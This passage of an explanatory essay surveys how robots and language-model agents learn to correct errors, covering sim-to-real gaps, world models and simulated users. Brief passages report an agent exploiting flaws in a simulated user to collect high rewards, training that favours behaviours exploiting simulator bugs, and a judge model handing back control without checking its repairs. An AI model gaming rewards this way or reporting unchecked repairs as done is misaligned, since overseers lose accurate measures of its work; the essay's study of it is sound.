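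The newest leaders may also no longer be examples of models without physical training. Playground found that, among 21 language models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81). But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which on the index's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a given rival by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2's rating was 190 points higher than predicted. Playground believes that AI labs have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause of these gaps.

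A general improvement in spatial reasoning could have the same effect. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra had already stood out for the 3D models it built of houses, circuit boards and a car's transmission, and OpenAI's summary of that model's training data gives no sign of robot recordings. But GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model, and such a summary might leave out practice in a robot simulator.

If Playground is right, the latest scores can't show how well a model without physical training corrects physical errors. Berman and colleagues' tests are more useful for that question because they show what a general-purpose chat model can do with no robotics training.

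## Do models trained on robot data correct errors better?

If physical data taught error correction, models trained on robot recordings should correct errors better than chat models. *Spotter* tested this directly with two robot policies, and both did very badly. One was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The other was Cosmos Policy, which was developed from a video model and both chooses movements and predicts future camera images. In one run, the gripper closed beside a lime, and the arm then moved toward the plate as if it were holding the fruit.

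### Three more tries at a failed grasp

The test left out detection. A program with access to the simulator's hidden state stopped the robot as soon as a grasp failed, and the policy got three more attempts. A failure counted as repaired if any of the three lifted the object. The researchers collected 320 failed grasps for each condition, all from pick-and-place tasks in simulated kitchens, and tried three kinds of help:

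- They rewound the simulator to just before the failed grasp and let the policy act again with different random choices.
- They left the scene as it was and told a vision-language model that the grasp had failed. It looked at the camera images and wrote an instruction for the next attempt. Only π0.5 took this test, because Cosmos Policy can't use new instructions.
- They fine-tuned each policy on recoveries from its own runs, then rewound the simulator as before.

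In every condition, the policies repaired fewer than one failure in ten. After fine-tuning, Cosmos Policy repaired 8.1% of failures and π0.5 repaired 8.4%, with three attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 3% per attempt. When they started from the beginning, the same policies completed 53% and 57% of whole pick-and-place tasks.

Part of this difference comes from selection, since policies fail more often in difficult scenes. Rewinding also gives a policy no information about what went wrong, so it tests whether the error was bad luck, and evidently it usually wasn't. The written instructions did provide information, but π0.5 had learned from short task descriptions and may not have been able to follow advice about where to put its fingers.

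Even a policy that seldom recovers could do well if it generated several retries and picked the right one. To test this, the researchers saved the simulator's state just after Cosmos Policy failed a grasp, ran eight continuations from that state, and recorded which ones grasped the object. They then used several scoring methods to rank each successful continuation against each failed one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

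In ordinary situations, just before a successful grasp, two of the methods, including the policy's own estimate of how well things would go, did clearly better than guessing. Both lost most of their accuracy after a failure. GPT-6 Astra, which saw only images from around the saved moment and the policy's predictions of what would follow, ranked 57% of pairs correctly in ordinary situations and 53% after a failure. Its task was hard because the continuations differed only slightly and video models can predict successes that don't happen.

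The researchers give two explanations. The first is that the policies learned from successful demonstrations, so the situations that follow a failure are unfamiliar to them, as the theory of imitation would predict. The second is that the policies see only the present moment, and a picture of an empty gripper above a lime doesn't show that the last attempt went too far to the left. The failure of fine-tuning is weak evidence against the first explanation, because the policies rarely recovered and so produced little data from which to learn recovery. Only about 3% of ordinary runs contained a usable recovery.

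### Adding a memory

In the full Spotter system, the robot keeps moving under its policy while vision-language models monitor it. A small model checks each short stretch of movement. If two checks in a row flag a possible problem, or the gripper seems to have closed on nothing, the small model calls a second, usually stronger model, the judge. The judge receives a history of the episode, including the failed attempt and a written record of the robot's positions and commands. It can take over with simple commands, such as moving the hand by a certain distance or returning the arm to an earlier pose. In the run with the lime, it sent the arm back to where it had been before the miss and moved the gripper to the right.

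The judge must also make a prediction it can check, such as that the gripper's fingers will stay more than 20 mm apart while the arm lifts. If the prediction fails, the judge must try a different kind of repair next. Without this rule, the judge tended to make a repair and hand back control without checking whether it had worked.

The table gives success rates with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. It also had one recorded example to consult in each case.

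| Test | Policy alone | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 67.9% | 73.5% |
| π0.5, the same kitchen tasks | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| π0.5, 50 simulated two-armed tasks | 47.2% | 57.0% |
| π0.5, three tasks on a real arm | 53% | 83% |

The real-robot result is based on 30 trials in each condition, of which 16 succeeded without supervision and 25 with it. The gain was largest on a task that required two placements in a row, where success rose from 30% to 70%.

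The improvement came from the judge's repairs rather than from better detection. When a perfect detector noticed each failed grasp and the arm simply backed off and tried again, success on the kitchen tasks rose by less than one percentage point. Any single repair rescued only about 10% to 20% of the episodes that the policy would otherwise have failed. Rescuing an episode is a stricter standard than lifting the object within three tries, but most single repairs still didn't save the task.

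So the robot policy supplied the skilled movement, and a general-purpose model supplied most of the correction. This counts somewhat against the idea that training on physical data teaches a model to correct errors. But the judge also benefited from a kind of practice. In the kitchen tests it could look up 77 general lessons that GPT had drawn from repeatedly trying tasks in a simulator, failing and starting again. One lesson was that a long object such as a cola bottle is best gripped in the middle. Putting a general-purpose model in charge also doesn't always improve results. When the weaker model Qwen planned every step in another system, Harness VLA, without being told whether the task was complete, the system did slightly worse than the policies alone.

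The supervisor had a memory and more general knowledge, so Spotter can't show how much the memory contributed. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory by giving one to the policy itself. They chose two tasks on which an earlier Physical Intelligence model kept failing: picking up flat objects such as chopsticks from a table at an unfamiliar height, and opening a fridge when it wasn't clear which way the door opened. They collected failed attempts and human demonstrations of what to do next, then fine-tuned two versions of the policy on them. One version could see its recent past, including the failed attempt, and the other saw only the present.

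The version with memory learned to change its approach after a failure and improved much more from the same corrections. The version without memory had no record of which side of the fridge door it had already tried.

Memory can also hurt performance if the training data contains no failures. Torne and colleagues kept a list of every instruction the policy had given itself during a long task, as a form of memory. In the demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appears once, because the person succeeded. A robot that misses twice has the instruction in its list three times, and this mismatch with the training data made it perform worse. A written summary that left out failed attempts worked much better. Seeing its recent failures therefore helped the policy only when it had learned what to do about them.

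### Making failures on purpose

Recordings contain few failures and seldom show what caused them, so Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, created failures in simulation. They stopped successful runs between two steps of the task, copied the simulator's state, changed one thing, and replayed the next step.

| What they changed | A possible result |
|---|---|
| Where the robot drove | It stopped facing the wrong way |
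| Whether the planned position was reachable | It found no path |
| How the gripper approached the object | The object slipped out |
| When the gripper opened or closed | It dropped the object on the way |
| How far a door or drawer was open | The object didn't fit through |
| Whether an earlier step had been done | It tried to carry something it wasn't holding |
| Which object the command referred to | It picked up the wrong bowl |

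The dataset included a failure only if it showed up in the images or the execution record and the robot could recover from where it had ended up. Each failure came from a single change, so its cause was known. Each example was labeled with whether the step was complete, what had gone wrong, which step to do next and how to do it. After filtering, the data covered about 148,000 simulated runs.

The researchers used this data to train Embodied-Corrector, a model that watches a robot and advises another system on what to do next. They also tested how often various models could name the cause of failures that none of the models had seen.

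| Model | Navigation failures | Manipulation failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| InternVL3-8B, general-purpose | 26.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general-purpose | 23.8% | 13.5% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B, built for embodied tasks | 16.9% | 19.3% |
| RynnBrain-8B, built for embodied tasks | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| RynnBrain-8B after training on failures | 58.2% | 54.6% |

Among the models of similar size, the two built for embodied tasks were worse than the general-purpose ones at diagnosing navigation failures and only slightly better at diagnosing manipulation failures. Training on labelled failures helped far more. Some of that improvement comes from familiarity with the test, since the researchers produced the test failures with the same seven kinds of change as the training failures. But the trained model also got better at planning in EB-ALFRED, a separate household simulation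 where it received no special prompts about failure.

A diagnosis is useful because the same failure can have many causes. If a cup isn't in the cupboard, the robot may have missed the cup, found the door closed or moved a different cup, and each needs a different repair. Pan and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis helps on EB-ALFRED, using three models that had no training on their failure data. Repeating that the attempt had failed helped little. Telling the models the cause raised their success rates from 22% to 28%, from 20% to 27% and from 20% to 24%. The models still failed most tasks, so they often couldn't turn a correct diagnosis into a working plan.

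Embodied-Corrector's advice also improved real robots' performance. On five tabletop tasks, with 20 trials of each, it raised π0.5's success rate from 45% to 62% and that of another policy, LingBot-VLA, from 51% to 70%, without further training of either policy. In simulation, π0.5's success rate on unfamiliar multi-step tasks rose only from 1.2% to 7.3%. On short, familiar tasks, the advice worsened performance, probably because it replaced instructions that the policy already understood.

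The paper also reports a 13.9-point gain in tests where GPT-5.5 wrote programs to control a robot and received advice after each attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.0% of the time on average with advice from an untrained RynnBrain, and 68.9% with advice from Embodied-Corrector. But it reached 65.2% when it corrected its own programs, so most of the gain made up for the untrained model's bad advice.

Inaccurate feedback can also harm training. When Pan and colleagues rewarded π0.5 for each step that the untrained RynnBrain judged complete, its average success on a set of simulated tasks fell from 74.8% to 71.0%. When the trained RynnBrain was the judge, success rose to 76.0%, with most of the benefit on long tasks. *LAGEA* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a vision-language model writes about what went wrong in each attempt and a program turns its comments into rewards for particular moments.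 In simulation, this improved on the best earlier methods by 5.3% to 17%, depending on the tasks.

### Learning from one's own failures

Embodied-Corrector learned from failures that researchers had arranged, but an agent can also learn from failures it causes itself. In an early example, Wang, Leong and colleagues (*E2CL*, 2024) trained small language models to plan chores in VirtualHome, a simulated household described entirely in text. The agent first learned from expert plans, then tried actions of its own. When an action was impossible, the simulator returned the reason, such as the agent being too far from a door.

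When the agent took a single step away from an expert plan, the expert's action served as the correction. When it explored freely, GPT-4o suggested a correction, and the researchers kept it if the simulator could carry it out. The agent then trained on these corrections and the simulator's explanations. In use, it predicted whether each action would fail and replaced those it expected to fail.

When an agent had only copied experts, 35% of its plans for new tasks could run from start to finish. Training on errors raised this to 47%, and checking each action in advance raised it to 57%. But the checks mostly removed impossible actions and didn't bring the plans any closer to the expert ones.

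A real robot seldom gets an explanation of its errors. It does have recordings of its own attempts, but as Physical Intelligence points out, a policy that simply copies what it did before will learn to make the same mistakes again. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, in *π*0.6*, describe the company's solution, a method called Recap:

1. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person takes over when something goes wrong and shows how to fix it.
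2. A separate network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each stretch of movement as positive or negative, depending on whether it brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy trains on all the data, labels included. When the robot is later put to work, the policy always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of movement that went with that label.

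To calculate the labels, let V be minus the predicted number of steps remaining. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before),

and the label is positive if A exceeds a threshold set for the task. Suppose a robot is 100 steps from finishing a folded shirt. If it is 80 steps away after 20 steps, A is −20 − 80 + 100 = 0, so it is exactly on schedule. If its arm has crumpled the shirt and 150 steps remain, A is −20 − 150 + 100 = −70. If it then smooths the shirt out and gets to within 90 steps in the next 20, A is −20 − 90 + 150 = 40.

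With a threshold of zero, the crumpling gets a negative label and the recovery gets a positive one, even though both belong to the same successful attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training couldn't separate a mistake from its correction like this, because its reward applied to the whole attempt.

Recap roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour on the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding a wide variety of laundry. Success rates were at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. In another test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time.

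These figures don't show whether the robots got better at correcting mistakes or made fewer of them. In the two-state model of error growth, an agent that makes an error in 1% of steps and recovers in 20% of the steps it spends off track is on track about 95% of the time. Either halving the error rate or doubling the recovery rate raises this to 97.6%. Stopping the new policy at a failed grasp, as in Spotter, would distinguish better correction from fewer mistakes.

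### Whose experience was it?

The weak recoveries in Spotter are little evidence about what a robot can learn by acting, because its policies learned mostly by copying people's successful movements. Although the policies controlled robots, their training was closer to watching than to practising, and an embodiment theorist could fairly compare them with Held and Hein's carried kittens. The results are, however, evidence against the belief that recordings of physical activity are enough to teach error correction.

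Amin and colleagues come closer to testing whether acting matters. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they trained one version of the policy on demonstrations and human corrections, and another on those plus the robot's own unaided attempts. The second version did better, but it also had more data, so the improvement may not come entirely from using the robot's own attempts. Each kind of data helped more on some tasks than on others, and combining them generally worked best.

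The benefits of this practice may be narrow. The researchers trained a separate specialist for each task and tested it in the setting where it had practised, so the results don't show that learning to fix a crumpled shirt helps a robot deal with spilled coffee. People also have to judge the attempts, reset the scene and sometimes intervene. The policy changes only between rounds of practice, not while the robot works.

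Later work suggests that one policy can use what others learned by acting. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a single general policy on demonstrations, human videos and runs by earlier models, including failures and the Recap specialists' attempts during their training. Labels recorded how long each run took, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment. In use, the policy receives a request to work fast, at quality 5 and without mistakes.

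With no further training on particular tasks, π0.7 roughly matched the specialists' success rates, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did. It did worse on all of the specialists' tasks when Ai and colleagues trained it without the earlier models' runs, and also when they kept those runs but removed the labels. Without labels, a policy can't distinguish good recorded movements from bad ones, so it learns something in between.

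A robot still had to crumple the shirts, but a different robot could learn from that experience. The experience therefore seems more like data, which developers can record, label and pass on, than something each agent must go through itself.

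## Can simulated feedback replace physical feedback?

If a robot can learn from another robot's experience, it might also learn from simulated experience. A simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time, and their mistakes don't damage real objects. But simulators only approximate the world, so a policy that works in one often does worse on a real robot. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

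### What simulators get wrong

Contact is especially hard to simulate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) explains that real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To run fast enough, simulators usually model contact at only a few points and simplify the friction, so a grip that holds a simulated cup may fail to hold a real one.

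Simulators also idealize sensors and motors. A real depth camera loses data at the edges of objects, and its noise varies with distance and surface, but many simulators add the same kind of random noise everywhere. Most simulators model motors as responding instantly, whereas real motors lag behind their commands. A battery's voltage can drop during a fast movement, which leaves the robot with less force than it had in training.

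Simulations also leave some things out entirely. Simulated rooms tend to be tidy and made of simple shapes, and simulated robots don't wear out. Simulated people usually follow preset movements and react in basic ways, so a robot might learn that people always step aside.

A simulator can supply feedback that the real robot won't get. For example, the training program may detect every collision and end the attempt when one happens. The robot then never practises what to do after a collision, and in the real world it may not detect one.

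Some inaccuracies in a simulator don't matter. A robot that grips firmly may hold a cup even if the cup is slightly more or less slippery than in the simulation. But robots that handle objects often fail at contact, where simulators are least accurate, so simulation may be better for learning a task than for learning to recover from a failed attempt.

### How a one-percent error grows

The simulation lemma, a result from 2002, limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, T, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let V be the total reward that a policy earns on average in the world, and V̂ the total it earns in the simulator. Then

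|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R T + ε_T T(T − 1)/4.

Here ε_R is the largest possible error in the simulator's average reward for a step, and ε_T is the largest possible error in its probabilities for the next state. The second error is measured in each situation as the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of all possible next states.

Suppose a robot earns one point for each of 100 steps on which it is holding a cup. The simulated cup never slips, so V̂ is 100. The real cup has a 1% chance of slipping after each step, and the robot can't pick it up again. The probabilities of slipping and of not slipping are each wrong by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. The simulator gets the rewards right, so ε_R is zero. The real total is

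V = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63.4.

The simulator therefore overestimates the policy by 36.6 points. The lemma allows up to 0.02 × 100 × 99/4 = 49.5. Lobel and Parr proved a tighter limit,

|V − V̂| ≤ T − (1 − ε_R)(2/ε_T)[1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᵀ],

which this example reaches exactly. Over ten steps, the same slipperiness would cost only 0.44 points out of 10.

The loss is so large because the robot can't recover after dropping the cup. If it had a one-in-five chance of picking the cup up again at each step, as in the two-state model of error growth, it would earn about 95 points and the simulator would be off by only about 5. Error correction can therefore make up for much of a simulator's inaccuracy, but the robot can't practise recovering from slips in a simulator that doesn't include them.

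### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

Lobel and Parr show that the limit doubles when the simulator is also used to choose the policy, because it can overestimate the chosen policy's performance and underestimate that of a better one. Training makes such errors likely because it searches for policies with high simulated scores. Each score is the policy's real performance plus the simulator's error, so the search tends to select policies whose performance the simulator overestimates.

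A simulator that is accurate on average can still lead training to choose a behaviour that fails in reality. For example, suppose one way for a robot to grip a cup works 80% of the time in both the simulator and the real world. Another grip pushes a fingertip through the cup's wall, which works 95% of the time in the simulator because of a contact bug, but almost never in reality. Training in the simulator will settle on the second grip, even if the simulator is right about thousands of others.

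The problem gets worse when the simulator is a model learned from data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma with an extra term for how far a policy departs from the one that collected the data. As the policy changes during training, it can reach situations that the data barely covers.

### Three ways to narrow the gap

Domain randomisation varies features of the simulator, such as lighting, friction and object positions, so that a policy has to work across many versions. The hope is that the real world will be like one more version. In an early example from 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a vision system only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. But randomisation doesn't remove an error that every version shares. If simulated fingertips can pass through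 cups at every level of friction, training will still favour a grip that wouldn't work on a real cup.

In system identification, engineers measure the real machine, including its delays, and set the simulator to match. This method contributed to one of the field's best-known successes: in 2023, drones with controllers trained in simulation beat human champions at racing. Measurement alone isn't enough when the simulator's equations are wrong, for example if they treat a soft object as rigid. Aljalbout and colleagues describe networks that learn the difference between simulated and real movements and correct the simulator's predictions.

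Developers can also fine-tune the policy on real data. In a 2019 experiment by Stephen James and colleagues, an arm trained in simulation succeeded in 70% of its attempts to grasp unfamiliar real objects. Further training that included 5,000 real grasps raised this to 91%. Simulation had replaced most of the physical practice, but failures fell by more than two-thirds after the arm also trained on real grasps.

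### Simulators that predict real results

By 2026, some simulators could predict fairly well which policies would work on real robots. *SIMPLE* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for humanoid robots that includes 60 tasks, such as bending to pick something up or carrying an object between tables. It uses one program to calculate contacts and another to produce realistic images. Its ranking of policies closely matched earlier results on real robots. Policies trained on its data also worked on real humanoids without further training, in settings similar to the simulated ones.

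*Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang et al., 2026) similarly found that simulated data could replace real data "under controlled conditions". Both teams evaluated their own simulators, and a correct ranking is a modest achievement because a simulator that added 20 points to every policy's score would still rank the policies perfectly.

Neither result shows that a robot can learn error correction this way. The training data for SIMPLE included only successful runs. After a failed attempt, Genie Sim's automated data collection returns the simulator to an earlier state and tries another plan. This collects successes efficiently, but a real robot can't be reset to an earlier state like this. The developers could keep the failures as training data instead, as Pan and colleagues did for Embodied-Corrector.

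### A missed grasp that looks like a success

Many developers now want to use learned world models as simulators. These models take a camera image and a list of robot movements and generate a video of what should happen next, so nobody has to write equations for how towels or water move. But they can produce convincing videos of things that wouldn't happen.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing generated videos with recordings of real robots. Each model received the first image from a recording and every movement the robot then made. The robots picked up fruit, hung towels, poured water and opened or closed drawers for about two minutes at a time. Around 40% of their attempts failed. In one recording, the gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the generated video showed it picking the fruit up.

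Every model tested was much better at predicting the robot than the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds of recordings from one robot, the AgiBot G2, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for arm position but 45.4 for object position. This makes sense because the list of movements largely determines where the arm goes, whereas the object's position depends on contact.

The table shows results for the same robot. "Positions" combines the scores for arms and objects. "Outcomes" is the average share of statements about the real result, such as whether the gripper was holding the fruit, that were also true in the generated video.

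| Model | Positions, first 30 s | Positions, full run | Outcomes, first 30 s | Outcomes, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 81 | 73 | 73 | 60 |
| Cosmos 3 | 67 | 25 | 53 | 33 |
| Ctrl-World | 57 | 29 | 51 | 38 |
| IRASim | 54 | 38 | 56 | 42 |
| DreamDojo | 54 | 18 | 53 | 38 |

GE-Sim 2.0 did best, but its developers had already trained it on an earlier AgiBot robot. Its lead over the next-best model was much smaller on a different make of robot. Even on the AgiBot, it got about four in ten outcomes wrong over full runs. About 20% of the attempts in the AgiBot training data were failed or clumsy, but that was evidently not enough to teach the models what a miss looks like.

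A policy trained in such a model could learn to carry on with an empty hand after a missed grasp, as the robot with the lime did. If the generated video shows the fruit in the gripper even when the grasp misses, a miss gets the same reward as a success. Training then doesn't reward the robot for aiming better or checking its grip.

Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that common measures of video quality miss the kinds of failure that determine whether policies trained on generated videos succeed. Vision-language models that judged whether a task was complete were also unreliable, and combining several didn't cancel out their biases.

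Keeping predictions short limits how much error builds up, as the simulation lemma suggests. GE-Sim's overall score was 86 after ten seconds and 63 after two minutes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists other precautions, including estimates of the model's uncertainty and continued practice in the real world. An uncertainty estimate helps only if it is high where the model is wrong, so it would miss the error if the model predicted fruit in an empty gripper with high confidence.

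### Customers who are too polite

Developers also train and test agents without bodies in simulations. Customer-service agents, for example, often practise with a language model that plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

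The simulated users made the agent's job easier. People often wrote very short messages and left out details, whereas the simulated users tended to give all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, about 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while many simulated users calmly tried something else. An agent that practises with these simulated users therefore gets fewer signs that it has made a mistake.

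An agent can do worse on some tasks with easy simulated customers than with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) selected tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded with a simulated user, then tested them with real users in the United States. The agent succeeded with real users 31% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Part of the difference between simulated and real results is probably chance, because five attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. But the choice of simulated user also mattered. On the full set of shopping tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% when only the model playing the customer changed.

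The mismatch also affects training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants. Training with a model told to act like a user made no clear difference, since people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. Training with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58%. In a separate benchmark, the choice of simulated user mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

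An agent can also exploit flaws in a simulated user, as a robot exploits a contact bug. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a training run in which an agent kept earning high rewards from the model that played its user. When a different model played the user, the agent's scores rose at first and then fell. A version trained with more randomness earned lower rewards but held up better with the second model, much as one would expect from domain randomisation. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a small user simulator built from human conversations did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. All nine were language models, so real customers might respond differently.

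### Copied websites and mock tools

Agents that use the web often train on copies of websites, where they can't buy anything by mistake. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) argues that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robotics, if the copy works like the original. This is plausible because a button can behave identically on both sites, whereas a simulated cup never behaves exactly like a real one. But the "real" sites in the paper's experiment were also copies, from a benchmark called WebArena.

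Agents seem to do worse on live sites than on copied ones. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that GPT-5 completed 48.3% of tedious tasks on copied sites and 31.4% of 70 tasks on real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 36.8% to 24.3%. The two sets of tasks differed, so those on real sites may just have been harder. Real sites also change often, and many block automated visitors. *WebForge* (2026) describes adding pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to copied sites, because earlier copies had left them out.

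Some simulations are broken in ways that would teach an agent the wrong lesson. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites and found that only 48.6% of the tasks on them were possible. Some links led nowhere, and some pages contradicted the site's database. An agent that fails an impossible task gets the same signal as one that made a mistake, so it may abandon a correct method. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8%, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better on other benchmarks.

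Mock tools, programs that imitate services such as a payment system, seem to have been tested less in this way. Even when people played the customers in Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent used a mock shop. The study therefore measured only the loss from simulating the customer, and a real shop's slow or incomplete replies could add to it. For example, a mock database that always returns every row gives an agent no practice at noticing missing rows.

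### When to trust a simulated correction

Simulated feedback works best when the simulation closely matches the real environment. A coding agent's sandbox runs the same programming language and tests as an ordinary computer, so a repair that works there will usually work elsewhere. Routes through a building are also fairly easy to simulate, since they depend mostly on where the walls are. Grasping a slippery cup or dealing with an angry customer is much harder to simulate, and an agent that practises these in a poor simulator may improve only within that simulator.

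A simulator used to train error correction has to reproduce failures accurately. If it reproduces every successful grasp but records misses as successes, it could produce a capable robot that never checks its grip. Developers can test for this by replaying recorded failures, as Duan and colleagues did, and counting how many also fail in the simulator. They could test a simulated customer the same way, by checking whether it objects to the mistakes that real customers objected to. Testing an agent in a second simulator takes less work and can expose overfitting to the first, but it won't reveal a mistake that both simulators share.

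These checks all need records of what really happened, but the records can come from another agent's experience. Simulation therefore reduces the need for physical feedback but doesn't remove it.

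## Does the lack of a body cap what language-model agents can do?

Even if an agent can learn from other agents' physical records, having no body might limit what it can learn, how reliably it works, or how fast it progresses. For example, an agent that designs medicines might never learn how a molecule behaves in a living person, might learn this but often choose the wrong molecule, or might choose well but still have to wait years for each clinical trial.

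An agent with no connection to anything that moves can't, by definition, carry a box, so it can't do every job a person can. People disagree about how much of a limit remains once someone connects the agent to a robot or a laboratory.

### What language leaves out

Some prominent computer scientists think that language models miss the structure of the physical world. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, who writes that language models learn "the statistical structure of text", while world models learn the structure of space and time, including how objects respond to force. According to LeCun, who left Meta to start a new AI company, a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example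 of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the mug. He considers this much more complex than predicting the next word.

Hebert's remark that chatbots can't pick up a mug appeared in June 2026. Within months, GPT-6 Astra could reliably put a block in a bowl with a real robot arm, so the remark is wrong if it describes a lasting limit on such models. But Astra had learned from images as well as text, so its success doesn't show that text alone contains the structure of space.

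A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. Astra did worst at tasks that depend on exact positions, and no model got any laundry into a washing machine. Li and LeCun would expect trouble with tasks like these, but poor vision and lack of practice could also explain the failures.

World models don't yet reliably supply what language models lack. Li divides them into three types. Renderers produce convincing images but can't be trusted to teach robots much, simulators reproduce physical structure faithfully, and planners predict what a robot should do. The models that showed a missed grasp as a success were behaving like renderers. A world model could learn about force from recordings of other machines. Li and LeCun therefore give a reason to change the training data and the type of model, but not necessarily to give each agent a body.

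LeCun's earlier argument about accumulating errors implied that long tasks would stay out of reach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that time rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. If agents never corrected errors and failed at a constant rate within each task, that rate must have fallen 1,440-fold in four years. Better error correction probably accounts for some of the improvement.

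A 50% success rate is a low standard, however. If the failure rate were constant over time, an agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. Real failures aren't spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how a very capable agent can still be too unreliable to work unsupervised.

### Experience without a body

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents need experience of their own, but they don't claim it has to be physical. They think useful human data is running out and that imitating people can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

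Silver and Sutton also object to training on human ratings. A rater who judges an action before anyone sees its consequences can't reward a strategy the rater doesn't appreciate, which puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment, such as exam results for a tutor or measured strength for an agent that designs materials. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty.

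Silver and Sutton warn that without such signals, an agent becomes an echo chamber for existing human beliefs. An agent that learned to reason from people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from people of 300 years ago would use Newton's laws. People needed experiments to move from the first explanation to the second. Reflection has the same limit, since thinking can't supply evidence the agent has never received. But an agent can get that evidence through a computer. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that monitor environmental sensors, point a telescope or remotely control a laboratory's robotic arm.

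The prediction that experience needn't be physical has held up well. Agents have proved major theorems using proof checkers, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Its best run cost $18,817, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Human data remains important, though, since Astra's training began with it.

Silver and Sutton also expected agents to keep learning over months or years, but agents have done less well at this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept notes on a complex board game and did no better after 30 trials. The game needed no body, so the failure must have another cause. Astra's later success at learning games suggests that this weakness may be temporary, but those games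 were different from the one in the experiment.

Others expect larger models and software feedback to be enough, with robots connected where a task needs them. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Import AI argues that AI already automates a major part of AI research, because it writes code and increasingly writes the tests and checks the results. Supporters can also point to Playground's finding that models better at coding are usually better at controlling robots.

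AI research is a good test of this position because people do it almost entirely at a computer. If agents fail at it, the lack of a body is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Tasks with a clear score

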